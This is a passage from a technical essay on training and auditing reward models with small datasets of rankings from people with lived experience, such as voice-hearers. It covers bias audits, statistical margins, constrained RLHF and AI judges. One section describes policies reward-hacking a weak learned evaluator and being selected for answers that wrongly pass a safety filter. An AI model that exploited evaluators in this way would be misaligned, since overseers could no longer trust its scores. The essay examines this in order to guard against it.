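The gaps by gender and age in PRISM are only a few points, which might seem reassuring. But an average over all subjects says little about the few prompts on which experience matters. Suppose a reward model predicts 70% of everyone's choices on ordinary subjects. On prompts about hearing voices, it always scores the referral reply higher, so it gets 70% of the crowd's choices right but only 20% of the voice-hearers'. If 2% of the voice-hearers' comparisons are about voices, their overall accuracy is

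0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 20% = 69%

For people who hear voices, a 50-point gap in accuracy on the subject they know best has become a one-point gap. It shrinks further if the auditor sorts people only by broad categories. If one woman in 200 hears voices, and the model is as accurate for all other women as it is for the crowd, its accuracy for women as a whole is 69.995%, compared with 70% for the crowd.

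The choice of prompts therefore matters more than the amount of data. An auditor would need about 8,600 independent comparisons from voice-hearers on general subjects to distinguish 69% from 70% with reasonable confidence. Thirty comparisons about voices would be enough to distinguish 20% from 70%.

Opposite biases can also cancel out in an overall score, as Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found when they audited 27 models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. One test measured how often a model gave a higher score to a sentence that fitted a stereotype than to one that contradicted it. A popular Skywork reward model favored the stereotype 51% of the time overall, which is close to neutral, but 64% of the time for gender, 58% for professions, 43% for race and 40% for religion. (These percentages are converted from the published log-odds.) Across the wider set, a model's base model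 family was a better predictor of how well it avoided stereotypes than its rank on the standard benchmark.

General prompts may also make people look more alike than they are. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tried to predict the choices of 1,396 PRISM participants. Information about the individual improved accuracy by at most 0.13 points, while a better model of everyone's choices improved it by 1.11. Participants did differ consistently, especially in how much they liked long answers, but a typical participant held only six conversations, too few to measure those differences well.

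### Disability and illness

The 2026 audits of reward models cover gender, race, religion, profession and dialect, but not disability or illness. The closest result is from *Reward Model Perspectives*, which used BBQ, a test of stereotypes. BBQ describes a situation involving people from different groups and asks a question that someone relying on a stereotype would answer too readily. Often the correct answer is that the description doesn't give enough information. All seven reward models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women. This result concerns what reward models have absorbed about disabled people, but a model that avoided every stereotype could still choose a reply that disabled people find useless.

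Audits that use disabled people's judgements have tested models other than reward models. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), people with disabilities rated the toxicity of online comments, some of them ableist (prejudiced against disabled people). On average, GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and every specialised toxicity classifier in the study rated the ableist comments as less toxic than the participants did. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) extended the approach to disabled people in the United States and India, with comments in English and Hindi.

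A reward model that underrates harm in the same way could still choose the right replies, because only the order of its scores within a prompt matters. The language models' ratings of ableist comments rose and fell with those of the disabled participants, so the models got at least part of the order right. This doesn't show whether they would correctly order two replies to a disabled person's own question. To test that, people with the disability would need to rank such replies.

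## What datasets from people with lived experience show so far

The direct test of a lived-experience dataset would be to add a few hundred rankings from an affected group to a large crowd dataset, train the reward model with and without them, and ask members of the group to judge the difference. Neither the studies described above nor the ones that come closest did this. One trained language models on unranked advice from mental health forums. Another used a few hundred human comparisons, but they came from mental health professionals. Others compared disabled people's labels with those of crowd workers or language models, without training a model on either.

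### Forum advice in place of rankings

In *Aligning with Lived Experience*, Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026) built COPES, a dataset from Reddit forums about trauma, psychosis and anxiety, compulsive disorders, mood disorders, and coping and therapy. It contains 4,455 posts from 2011 to 2021 that asked for peer support and had at least three comments. They dropped comments with a score below one. Reddit gives every new comment one point, so this removed only comments that readers had voted down.

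GPT-4.1 wrote a preferred and a rejected answer for each post. The preferred answer was its summary of the comments. For the rejected answer, the researchers first tried summarising downvoted comments, but found that downvotes often reflected engagement more than relevance. They instead had GPT-4.1 write bad replies based on a list of 11 ways to support someone badly, such as dismissing their feelings. The dataset therefore contains advice from forum members, but no forum member chose between two answers.

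The researchers trained three small models, each with about four billion parameters. Qwen and Gemma are general-purpose, and MediPhi specialises in medicine. They first trained the models to imitate the preferred answers, then used DPO to train them on the preference pairs. For scoring, another language model split each answer into separate recommendations. A recommendation counted as aligned if it closely matched one the community had given on a similar post.

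| Model | Alignment before training | After imitation | After imitation and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Gemma | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MediPhi | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Nearly all the gain came from imitation. The comparisons added nothing for two of the models and 0.01 for Qwen, which is about the standard error of an average over the 668 test posts. The pairs were probably too easy. In the running example, such a pair would set the coping reply against one that told the man to pull himself together. Voice-hearers and crowd workers would mostly make the same choice, and the model would learn nothing about whether the coping reply is better than the referral reply. COPES shows that about 3,100 community answers can change a small model's advice, but it gives little evidence about what comparisons can do.

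The gains also varied by forum, and the pattern differed between models. On posts about trauma, Gemma's alignment doubled while Qwen's rose by 20%. On posts about compulsive disorders, Qwen's rose almost fivefold, presumably from a very low start, while MediPhi's fell by 17%. All three models improved on psychosis and anxiety, by 20% to 77%. However, imitation made Qwen's answers on these forums 13% less similar in topic to the community's. Chandra and colleagues found that the answers had drifted towards general support and away from specifics such as symptoms, so a model's answers could match what voice-hearers recommend but contain less about hearing voices.

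Training also changed the kind of advice the models gave. Chandra and colleagues report an overall shift towards practical problem-solving and away from emotion-focused advice, which aims to soothe distress. On trauma posts, however, emotion-focused advice was still the most common kind from all three models, and MediPhi gave more of it than before training. The overall shift is odd because 71% of the training posts involved emotion-focused coping and only 37% involved problem-solving. It also fits poorly with *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Yoo, Rodriguez and Shi, 2025), which reports that 17 people with depression who had tried a chatbot valued emotional support, along with information, personalisation, privacy and help in a crisis.

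The method may have caused some of this shift. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to leave out generic openings when it summarised the comments, which could have removed expressions of sympathy. The score counts only recommendations, so a statement like "this happened to me too" doesn't affect it, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss this kind of support. They also warn that forums can spread stigma and harmful advice. No forum member judged the trained models' answers, so nobody knows whether the people who wrote the original advice would have liked them.

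### 250 comparisons from professionals

*Eeyore* (Liu, Brie and colleagues, 2025) uses the preference dataset closest in size to a lived-experience dataset. Eeyore is a language model with eight billion parameters that plays a client with depression so that trainee counsellors can practise. The team first trained it on 3,042 real conversations, each paired with a profile of the client's symptoms and circumstances. They then used DPO on 1,933 machine-made pairs, in which the rejected reply followed a profile with 30% of its details altered.

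Ten mental health professionals then chatted with the model. At each turn, the model generated two replies, and they chose the one that sounded more like a real depressed person with that profile. They made 317 judgements and had a clear preference in 82% of them. In most of the rest, they called the two replies equally good. The researchers discarded the less confident judgements and used the remaining 250 for a final round of DPO.

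The effect of those 250 comparisons is unknown because the researchers did not test a version of the model without the final round. They explain that human evaluation was expensive and that their automated interviewer was little help, since its scores were nearly the same for all the systems. Fifteen counsellors and psychology students rated the finished model above two simulators built on GPT-4o on all five qualities, although some of the differences could be due to chance. The final round made only about 31 updates (one pass through 250 comparisons in batches of eight), compared with about 240 in the round before.

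The design is still useful to a project with few rankings. Training on the large, cheap dataset first and the small human one last means the human judgements influence the model last, and no one has to choose how much weight to give them. *PAFO*'s simulations used the same order, and results improved for the minority but got worse for the majority. Eeyore has only one task, so there is no majority for it to serve less well. The professionals also judged replies from the model they were helping to train, so they were choosing between replies it was likely to write, unlike the rejected answers in COPES.

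The researchers chose the ten professionals for their training in counselling or psychology. Someone who has been depressed might have picked different replies, perhaps because people hide things from counsellors.

### Where experience changes the label

The clearest evidence that affected people label data differently comes from speech recordings. The Sep-28k dataset contains three-second podcast clips of people who stutter. Three annotators without clinical training marked each clip for five signs of stuttering. Two researchers who stutter later revised the labels for a sample of 2,621 clips and changed more than a quarter of them. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) compares the two versions.

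| Sign | Only the original annotators marked it | Only the relabelling marked it | Share of clips that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonged sound | 288 | 35 | 12.3% |
| Block (a stuck pause or gasp) | 251 | 67 | 12.1% |
| Filler, such as "um" | 193 | 85 | 10.6% |
| Repeated sound | 119 | 110 | 8.7% |
| Repeated word | 88 | 55 | 5.5% |

In 73% of the disagreements, the original annotators had marked a stutter where the relabellers found none. Charan, an AI researcher who stutters and helped with the relabelling, told Tang and colleagues that the original annotators seemed to have followed rigid rules that counted any pause as a block. He listened for strain in the voice and changes in breathing, and could tell when someone was just thinking. He and another interviewee could also hear stutters that speakers tried to hide, for example by swapping one word for another.

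The relabelling had given priority to clips on which all three original annotators agreed, so their agreement did not rule out a shared mistake. A quality check that keeps only matching judgements, like the one NVIDIA used for HelpSteer3-Preference, would have kept these labels too.

The numbers may overstate the effect of experience. One person did most of the relabelling, and some of the changes may reflect that person's habits. The original annotators also agreed very little about prolonged sounds (0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so another team of fluent speakers might have changed many labels too. There is often a fact about whether a speaker was stuck, which people who stutter are well placed to recognise, but no such fact settles whether the coping reply is better than the referral reply. The stuttering results are better evidence that experience helps people interpret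 what someone is going through, which is only part of what a voice-hearer does when ranking replies.

Training might give other annotators the same knowledge. Annotators for *AUTALIC* (2024), a dataset of sentences about autism, attended an orientation session on the history of prejudice against autistic people and on its well-meaning forms, such as awareness campaigns that leave out autistic people's views. This may well help with written language, but Charan could not think of a way to turn his sense of a speaker's breathing into a rule, and some of what voice-hearers know may be just as hard to put in a manual.

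Language models are a doubtful substitute too. *Beyond Keywords* (2025) asked several of them to label possible prejudice against autistic people from different points of view. They reproduced the labels of biased annotators better than those of the autistic community. Many kept marking sentences containing "aspie", a word some autistic people use for themselves, as ableist even when the prompt included human labels that disagreed. Stronger models may now do better, but a developer who asks a language model to turn 300 rankings from voice-hearers into 30,000 synthetic ones should first test it on held-out rankings from the group, because the synthetic rankings may reflect the crowd's views instead.

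### When disabled people preferred the AI's notes

Affected people don't always favour labels from their own community. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, had GPT-4o write seven short stories about people with different disabilities. They asked 110 people with those disabilities to mark any ableist phrases, explain the problem and suggest a correction. GPT-4o did the same task. Just over 100 other disabled people then judged both sets of notes, believing both came from an AI.

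They agreed with the AI's notes and the human notes equally often, 72.3% of the time on average. Asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI's notes, 23.4% chose the human ones, and the rest had no preference. The human notes were slightly better at finding ableist phrases in six of the seven stories, and the AI's were better at correcting them in six.

The result is less surprising given how the researchers made the human notes. They included a phrase if at least two participants had objected to it for similar reasons, then merged the explanations with GPT-4o's help, keeping the participants' wording where they could. The human notes therefore combined several people's writing, while the AI's had one style throughout, with neat bullet points and cautious phrases. Participants praised the AI's consistency and accessible style, and they valued the emotional depth of the human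 notes. The stories were also fairly easy for GPT-4o, which had written them. The sentences in *Beyond Keywords* were harder because their meaning could depend on whether the speaker belonged to the community.

If voice-hearers rank whole replies, a tidy reply that makes a referral may rank above a clumsily written one that offers coping advice. A reward model trained on those rankings can't distinguish a preference for the advice from a preference for the layout. Smith and colleagues could separate the two because they asked about each phrase, explanation and correction as well as the overall preference. A project could also edit its replies to a similar length and polish before anyone ranks them.

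### Whether the choices are stable

One participant in that study had seen nothing ableist in a story until the notes pointed it out. An opinion formed during the task may be sincere, but it may also depend on what the person read first. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many judgements used to train reward models are formed this way or are even less reliable. Some annotators have no opinion and answer because the form requires it. Others build a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention, or misunderstand the task. Only some judgements express a view the person would still hold a week later, but standard training treats all judgements alike.

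Their evidence comes from PRISM, where they found 683 pairs of very similar prompts and answers, each pair rated by the same person. In 20% of the pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the text was identical and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, so they do not show that most ratings in PRISM were given without a real preference.

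PRISM participants scored answers side by side, so the same plain greeting might get 100 next to three bad answers and 50 next to three better ones, even if the person's taste had not changed. A reward model trained on PRISM comparisons uses only the order of answers on the same screen, and that order may be more consistent than the scores.

This objection does not apply in the same way to PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. When two prompts had the same meaning, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart.

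Removing unreliable annotators would shift the results. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results in one direction. But someone who gives nearly every prompt 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly favor people who give high harm ratings. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

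Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistent their judgements were, but they did not test whether experience of the subject makes judgements more consistent. It might, because people give answers with no opinion behind them mostly when the question means nothing to them, and someone who has received the referral reply dozens of times probably has an opinion of it. Experience may help less with preferences that people construct as they answer. A voice-hearer has more relevant memories than a crowd worker, and which of them come to mind could depend on how the previous night went. Someone might want the coping reply after an ordinary week and the referral reply after a frightening one. A filter for consistency would discard this variation, although it would be real information about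 what voice-hearers need.

A project could find out whether people disagree with each other or vary from day to day by showing them some of the same pairs again a week or two later. In the running example, voice-hearers choose the coping reply 80% of the time. If 80% of them always choose it and the other 20% never do, everyone will repeat their choice. If instead each person has an 80% chance of choosing it on any given day, they will repeat their choice only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. In the first case, the project would need to find out who the other 20% are, and in the second, what changes from day to day. Without repeats, both groups produce the same average, and the reward model learns the same score.

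Repeating items cannot reveal every problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and that both can be perfectly consistent. If voice-hearers and crowd workers read the instructions differently, the difference between their rankings will look like a difference in preference. Researchers could guard against this with little effort by asking a few annotators how they understood the question.

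### Disagreement within the group, and who belongs to it

Members of a group may disagree even when each person's judgments are consistent. In the first part of Smith and colleagues' study, people with the same disability read the same story and judged which sentences were ableist. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.18 among people with reduced mobility to 0.40 among people with intellectual or learning disabilities. It was 0.29 among people with mental health conditions. In one story, a blind character feels "a sense of accomplishment" at the smell of fresh coffee, and a third of the participants in the second part called this ableist. In Tang and colleagues' workshops, people who stutter and speech therapists also marked up the same recordings differently.

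Following even a clear majority preference can leave some people out. In the human notes from Smith and colleagues' study, people objected to a story that described a software engineer "with autism", because the wording did not match the community's preferences. But Tang and colleagues use both "disabled people" and "people with disabilities", since members of disabled communities differ over what they want to be called. A policy trained on the majority's choice would use that wording for everyone. The chatbot could copy the user's own wording here, but there may be no such clue for the referral and coping replies.

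The amount of disagreement a project finds also depends on whom it recruits, and the studies drew the line in very different places.

| Study | Whose judgements or advice it used |
|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Anyone who commented on a mental health forum |
| Liu and colleagues (*Eeyore*) | Counsellors and senior psychology students |
| Yoo and colleagues | People who reported having experienced depression |
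| Smith and colleagues | People who reported a disability and had a degree and some diversity or disability training |
| Tang and colleagues | People who stutter, many of them active in stuttering organisations, and two speech therapists |

Forum commenters may include relatives and passers-by. By contrast, Smith and colleagues' requirements probably produced careful annotators with a shared vocabulary. The human notes used terms such as "inspiration porn", which many disabled people have never had reason to use. About three quarters of the participants also reported more than one disability, so someone who annotated the story about a blind person might be just as qualified to annotate the one about mental illness.

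For voice-hearers, the choice of where to recruit could decide the result. Suppose that 90% of the members of a peer-support network prefer the coping reply, but only 50% of the patients at a clinic do. A dataset from 30 network members would favour the coping reply nine to one, while one from 30 patients would be evenly split. The 80% in the running example would require about three network members for every patient. Weighting can correct for this only if the project records how it found each person, and even then somebody has to decide the right mixture. Diagnosis is not an obvious basis for that decision, because some people who hear voices have never been diagnosed and others reject their diagnosis.

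### Answers the group never sees

A reward model can learn nothing from a well-chosen group with stable preferences if the replies the group ranks are all alike. Zhang and colleagues' work on this problem led them to collect Community Alignment, a crowd dataset. They first gave 15,000 people in five countries everyday prompts and asked them to choose between answers selected to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and the models' English answers matched the values of only 41% of people. Sampling several answers from one model seldom supplied the missing values, and making the models' word choice more random did not reliably supply them either.

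A further experiment showed how this blocks learning. The researchers replaced the human annotators with a GPT-4o judge that always tried to pick the answer closer to a given set of values, such as traditional values, and then trained Llama models on its choices. When the judge chose between PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, training had little effect, and the trained models beat the untrained ones only about half the time. When it chose between answers that a single model had written together, after being told to make them represent diverse values, the trained models won around 70% to 90% of the time. The judge and the prompts were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the answers the judge had to choose from.

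The same problem could ruin a small lived-experience dataset. Suppose a language model writes the coping reply 2% of the time. Only 8% of sets of four sampled replies would then contain at least one, so about 23 of the group's 300 rankings would involve a coping reply, and the other 277 would compare only referral replies. If varied sampling raised that share to 60%, as it did for traditional values, the same people would produce 180 useful rankings with the same effort.

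A general request for diverse values might not be enough, however. It could produce a religious referral, a secular one and a suggestion to call a relative, all of which send the man to get help. Zhang and colleagues knew in advance which values to cover because decades of international surveys had identified them. No comparable survey has identified which differences between replies matter to voice-hearers, so the group would have to help write the replies as well as rank them. Forum comments like those behind COPES could supply some of these replies, if the project presents them alongside plausible referrals rather than deliberately bad replies.

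Annotators' reasons could then guide the next round. In Community Alignment, 44% of the comparisons include a written explanation of the choice. If several voice-hearers explained that they picked the referral reply because the voice sounded new, the developer could write more prompts that differ only in whether the voice is new.

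## Using the group's rankings as a separate evaluator

A developer can keep the voice-hearers' rankings out of the pool and use them to check models trained on other people's comparisons. The simplest check is a held-out test, and the developer has to report its result separately because an overall average would hide it. A stricter developer could refuse to release any model that scores below a set minimum on this test. The developer could also use the rankings to train a second reward model that limits what the policy may do during training, or have a standing panel of voice-hearers judge each new version's answers.

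### What 300 comparisons can detect

If 300 comparisons are independent and a reward model's true accuracy is p, the 95% margin of error on its measured accuracy is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/300)

This is ±5.7 points when p is 50%, where it is widest, and ±5.2 when p is 70%.

Comparisons by the same person are rarely independent, since someone who likes practical advice will tend to choose it every time. If each person makes m comparisons, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then n comparisons are worth only n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose 15 people judge 20 pairs each and ρ is 0.1. Their 300 comparisons are then worth 300/2.9, or about 103, and the margin grows to ±9.6 points. A real project would have to estimate ρ from its own data.

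| People | Comparisons each | Effective number | Margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | ±5.7 |
| 30 | 10 | 158 | ±7.8 |
| 15 | 20 | 103 | ±9.6 |
| 15 | 100 | 138 | ±8.4 |

The effective number of judgements from those 15 people can't exceed 15/0.1, or 150, however many they make. Recruiting another 15 people therefore adds more than asking the first 15 for five times as many judgements.

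Developers often want to know which of two reward models is better for the group. If both models score the same 300 pairs, only the pairs they rank differently can show which is more accurate. The 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy is roughly 1.96 × √(D/n), where D is the share of pairs the models rank differently and n is the effective number of comparisons.

| Pairs the two models rank differently | Margin, 300 independent comparisons | Margin, 15 people with 20 each |
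|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±3.6 | ±6.1 |
| 20% | ±5.1 | ±8.6 |
| 40% | ±7.2 | ±12.2 |

Even 15 people are enough to detect some differences, such as the gap in the running example between 20% accuracy with the referral reply first and 80% with the coping reply first. But most improvements in published experiments are much smaller. When Oh and colleagues fine-tuned a small reward model on data from one country's raters, accuracy rose by 3.6 points, and the old and new models ranked about 19% of pairs differently. With 300 independent comparisons, the margin of error on that gain would be ±4.9 points. An 80% chance of detecting the gain would require about 1,150 comparisons.

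A developer could misuse this lack of precision by reporting that a new model is "not significantly worse" for voice-hearers. If the new and old models rank 20% of pairs differently and score equally well on rankings from 15 people, the new one could still be eight points worse.

### A minimum score for release

The same uncertainty affects a rule for deciding whether to release a reward model. Suppose the developer requires 95% confidence that the model predicts at least 60% of the group's choices. The model then has to score about 65% on 300 independent comparisons, or about 68% if the comparisons came from the 15 people. A model whose true accuracy is 65% would miss the 65% threshold a little less than half the time and the 68% threshold about seven times in ten.

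A developer could avoid these failures by accepting any measured score of 60% or more. But then a model with a true accuracy of 55% would pass about 15% of the time with the 15 people. Either way, the developer should choose the rule before seeing any scores.

### A floor on the group's reward

A release test comes after training, whereas a constraint affects the policy while it is still learning. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, analyse the case in which a developer maximises the reward of a target population but guarantees a minimum to a protected group. Each has its own reward model. With the crowd as the target population and voice-hearers as the protected group, the objective is

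maximise E_π[r_crowd] − β KL(π‖π₀), subject to E_π[r_group] ≥ J_min

E_π is the average over the prompts and the answers that policy π writes to them. KL(π‖π₀) measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point π₀, and J_min is the floor. The standard way to solve such a problem is to fold the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ, which can't be negative. The result is the Lagrangian:

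L(π, λ) = E_π[r_crowd + λ r_group] − β KL(π‖π₀) − λ J_min

Training alternates between two steps. The policy first learns to write answers with a high combined score, r_crowd + λ r_group. The algorithm then compares the group's average reward with the floor and adjusts the multiplier, with α as the step size:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_min − E_π[r_group]))

In the running example, the crowd's model scores the referral reply 0.85 higher than the coping reply, while the group's model scores the coping reply 1.39 higher. We set the group's score for the referral reply to zero, so its score for the coping reply is 1.39. The table shows the value λ settles at for each of several floors, with the same two-reply policy and β = 0.2 as before.

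| Floor on the group's average reward | How often the policy writes the coping reply | λ | Group's share of the weight, λ/(1 + λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 0.61 | 38% |
| 1.11 | 80% | 0.81 | 45% |
| 1.32 | 95% | 1.04 | 51% |

The multiplier, λ, acts like an upweight that changes during training. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) divides the combined training loss by 1 + λ, so the constraint's share of the weight is λ/(1 + λ). To make the policy write the two replies equally often, that share has to be 38%, close to the 40% that upweighting needed. Unlike with upweighting, the developer chooses the outcome and the algorithm finds the weight. If the policy meets the floor without help, λ falls to zero.

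The floor needs a fixed zero point, but comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Latham and Moharrami point out that a developer could instead require a minimum improvement over the starting policy, which doesn't depend on where zero lies.

The floor also applies to an average over prompts, so a policy could meet it by scoring well on questions about sleep and job applications while still writing referral replies whenever someone mentions a voice. A developer worried about this could average only over prompts about voices.

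Small datasets weaken the mathematical guarantee because the policy's true shortfall can be as large as the error in the group's reward model, plus a term that shrinks as the algorithm runs. Latham and Moharrami offer a cautious version that raises the floor by a bound on this error and returns no policy if it can't certify one. With 768 features and 300 comparisons, the bound would probably cover the whole range of possible scores, so the cautious version could certify nothing useful. Their experiment used about 74,000 training examples labelled for safety and helpfulness. It included no real protected group, and they evaluated the outcome using the same learned reward models.

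### Safe RLHF and its successors

The precedent for this approach is a method for making chatbots less harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers rank the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model and the harmlessness rankings to train a cost model, which gives harmful answers higher scores. They then trained the policy to maximise reward, using a multiplier to keep the average cost below a limit.

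The workers also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and an extra term in the loss pushed the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below zero. This gives the cost model a zero point, which comparisons alone don't provide. A lived-experience project could do the same by asking voice-hearers whether each reply is acceptable as well as which reply is better.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. The researchers tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 in place of the moving multiplier, and all of them gave a worse balance when GPT-4 judged the answers. The constraint wasn't the only reason harmful answers fell. The researchers also added new comparisons in each round and, from the second round, prompts on which the previous model had failed.

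Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a formal release test. Their method trains the policy on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. From the held-out costs, it calculates

upper bound = average cost + t × (standard deviation / √m)

where m is the number of test answers and t depends on the confidence the developer wants. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, it never returned an unsafe model. That fits the guarantee, although 30 trials can rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

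The release test has an important weakness for a small group. The learned cost model scores the answers, so the guarantee applies to that model's scores, not to people's judgements. If a group's reward model had wrongly learned to give some bad reply a high score, a test that used the same model would repeat the mistake. To catch this error, voice-hearers would have to judge the test answers themselves.

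*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and makes the trade-off as the model generates answers. This could suit a group whose floor needs revising, since the developer wouldn't have to retrain the model each time.

### How a policy exploits a weak evaluator

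A floor on the group's reward applies only to a learned model's prediction of what the group would like. If the 300 comparisons happened to include many preferred replies that mentioned headphones, the policy might meet the floor by adding a line about headphones to the referral reply. The multiplier makes this more likely because it keeps growing while the policy is below the floor, and each increase gives the policy more reward for exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

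*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already found that summaries improved at first and then got worse as a policy trained harder against a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a large reward model play the part of the human raters, so that they always knew the true score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised answers against those. When they did this by sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the true score followed the curve

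R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the results (this β is not the penalty weight used above). The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the learned score keeps rising. Reward models trained on more comparisons gave better true scores and were harder to exploit.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. They improved with four times as much data, but not with four passes through the same data. The experiments started from language models with no earlier training as reward models, so a developer with 300 comparisons is in a better position when starting from a global reward model. This is supported by *RewardUQ* (2026), which found that size and starting point mattered most to the performance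 of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty. In *PAFO*'s simulation, too, 300 comparisons were enough to improve an already trained model considerably.

High accuracy on ordinary replies still gives little protection, because optimisation favours replies that a reward model overrates. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that if answers that wrongly pass a safety filter tend to get the highest reward scores, then even when such answers are rare, one can become almost certain to be selected as the system samples more candidates.

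### Why the same rankings cannot train and test

The rankings used to train a group reward model that acts as a constraint cannot also serve as a separate test of that model. If it has memorised all 300 judgements, it will score 100% on them, although it could predict at most 80% of voice-hearers' new choices between the referral reply and the coping reply. Those rankings are not a separate test of the policy either, because the policy was trained to satisfy a model fitted to them.

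Using the group's rankings to choose between models can also inflate the chosen model's score on them, even if it never trained on them. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a reward model on the same 300 comparisons and keeps the one that scores highest. If every version has a true accuracy of 70% and their chance errors are unrelated, the highest score will be about 75% on average. Similar models make overlapping errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the developer still needs comparisons that weren't used in the selection to measure the chosen model's accuracy. In a related problem, repeated checks on the training data make a policy look safer than it is, so Chittepu and colleagues train against a stricter limit than the one they test.

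Splitting a small dataset leaves less data for both training and testing. If eight of the 15 people supply the training data and seven supply the test, the test has 140 comparisons, equivalent to about 48 independent ones, and the margin of error is ±14 points. Splitting by comparison instead of by person would keep more people in the test set, but the model could then score well by learning those individuals' habits.

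Cross-validation makes better use of the data. The developer divides the 15 people into five groups of three, trains on four groups, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has served as the test. Each comparison then tests a model that did not train on it. However, the result measures five slightly different reward models, not the final one. Because the final one trains on everyone's rankings, none would be left to test the final policy. Training the policy five times would also take far more compute than training the reward model five times.

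### Juries of predicted people

Jury learning, an earlier way of keeping a group's judgements distinct, simulated a panel. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from zero to four by five people from a pool of 17,280. They trained a model to predict each person's rating of a new comment, using the comment's text, the person's identifier in the dataset and the groups they belonged to.

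A moderator then fills 12 seats by characteristics such as race, gender and politics. The system repeatedly draws 12 matching people from the dataset and averages their predicted ratings. Its verdict is the median of those averages. The mix of seats can depend on the comment, so that more go to women when the comment is about women's issues. A developer could give half the seats to voice-hearers when a prompt mentions voices.

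The full model, which predicts individuals, had an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier and 0.81 for a version that used only people's groups. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. In a study with 18 moderators of online communities, the juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original dataset implied, and they changed 14% of the classifications.

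The votes on those juries were all predicted, and none of the jurors saw the comment. The model learned from thousands of annotators, each with at least 20 ratings. Fifteen voice-hearers with 20 comparisons each would match the number per person, but the model would have very little data for learning what voice-hearers share. Later research has supported the focus on individuals. According to Occhipinti and colleagues, recent studies found that people's own past judgements or stated values predict their ratings better than demographic labels do.

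### AI judges told to answer as a group member

Telling a language model to answer as a voice-hearer would be even cheaper. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this approach in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* with 23 open models and 43,402 human ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. They compared each model's predicted spread of ratings with the actual spread in a demographic group, before and after telling the model to judge as a member of that group.

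Without such an instruction, the models were closest to white and college-educated annotators. The instruction helped nearly all the base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. Among the 12 instruction-trained models, the kind developers normally use as judges, it made almost no difference on average, but predictions moved slightly closer to the ratings of white people and men, and further from those of Black people, Asian people and women.

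Telling a model to answer as a member of a group did the most harm to its ratings of offensiveness. The instruction lowered the match with Black annotators by 0.074 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, equivalent to moving about 30% of the predicted ratings one step in the wrong direction on a five-point scale. The match fell by 0.035 for women and 0.087 for Black women. The models seem to have applied a stereotype that these groups take offence easily. Women's real ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, but telling a model to answer as a woman made its ratings noticeably harsher. Larger models were no better at adopting a group's view.

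These results may exaggerate the problem for comparisons, because a judge that rates every text as more offensive can still rank two replies correctly. The study also didn't cover illness or disability, and its largest models had 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better. Still, there is no evidence here that an AI judge can replace voice-hearers, and Occhipinti and colleagues warn against using the method instead of recruiting people. A developer who wants to try it could check whether the instruction improves the judge's predictions of the 300 real comparisons. With 15 people, an improvement of less than about eight points could easily be due to chance.

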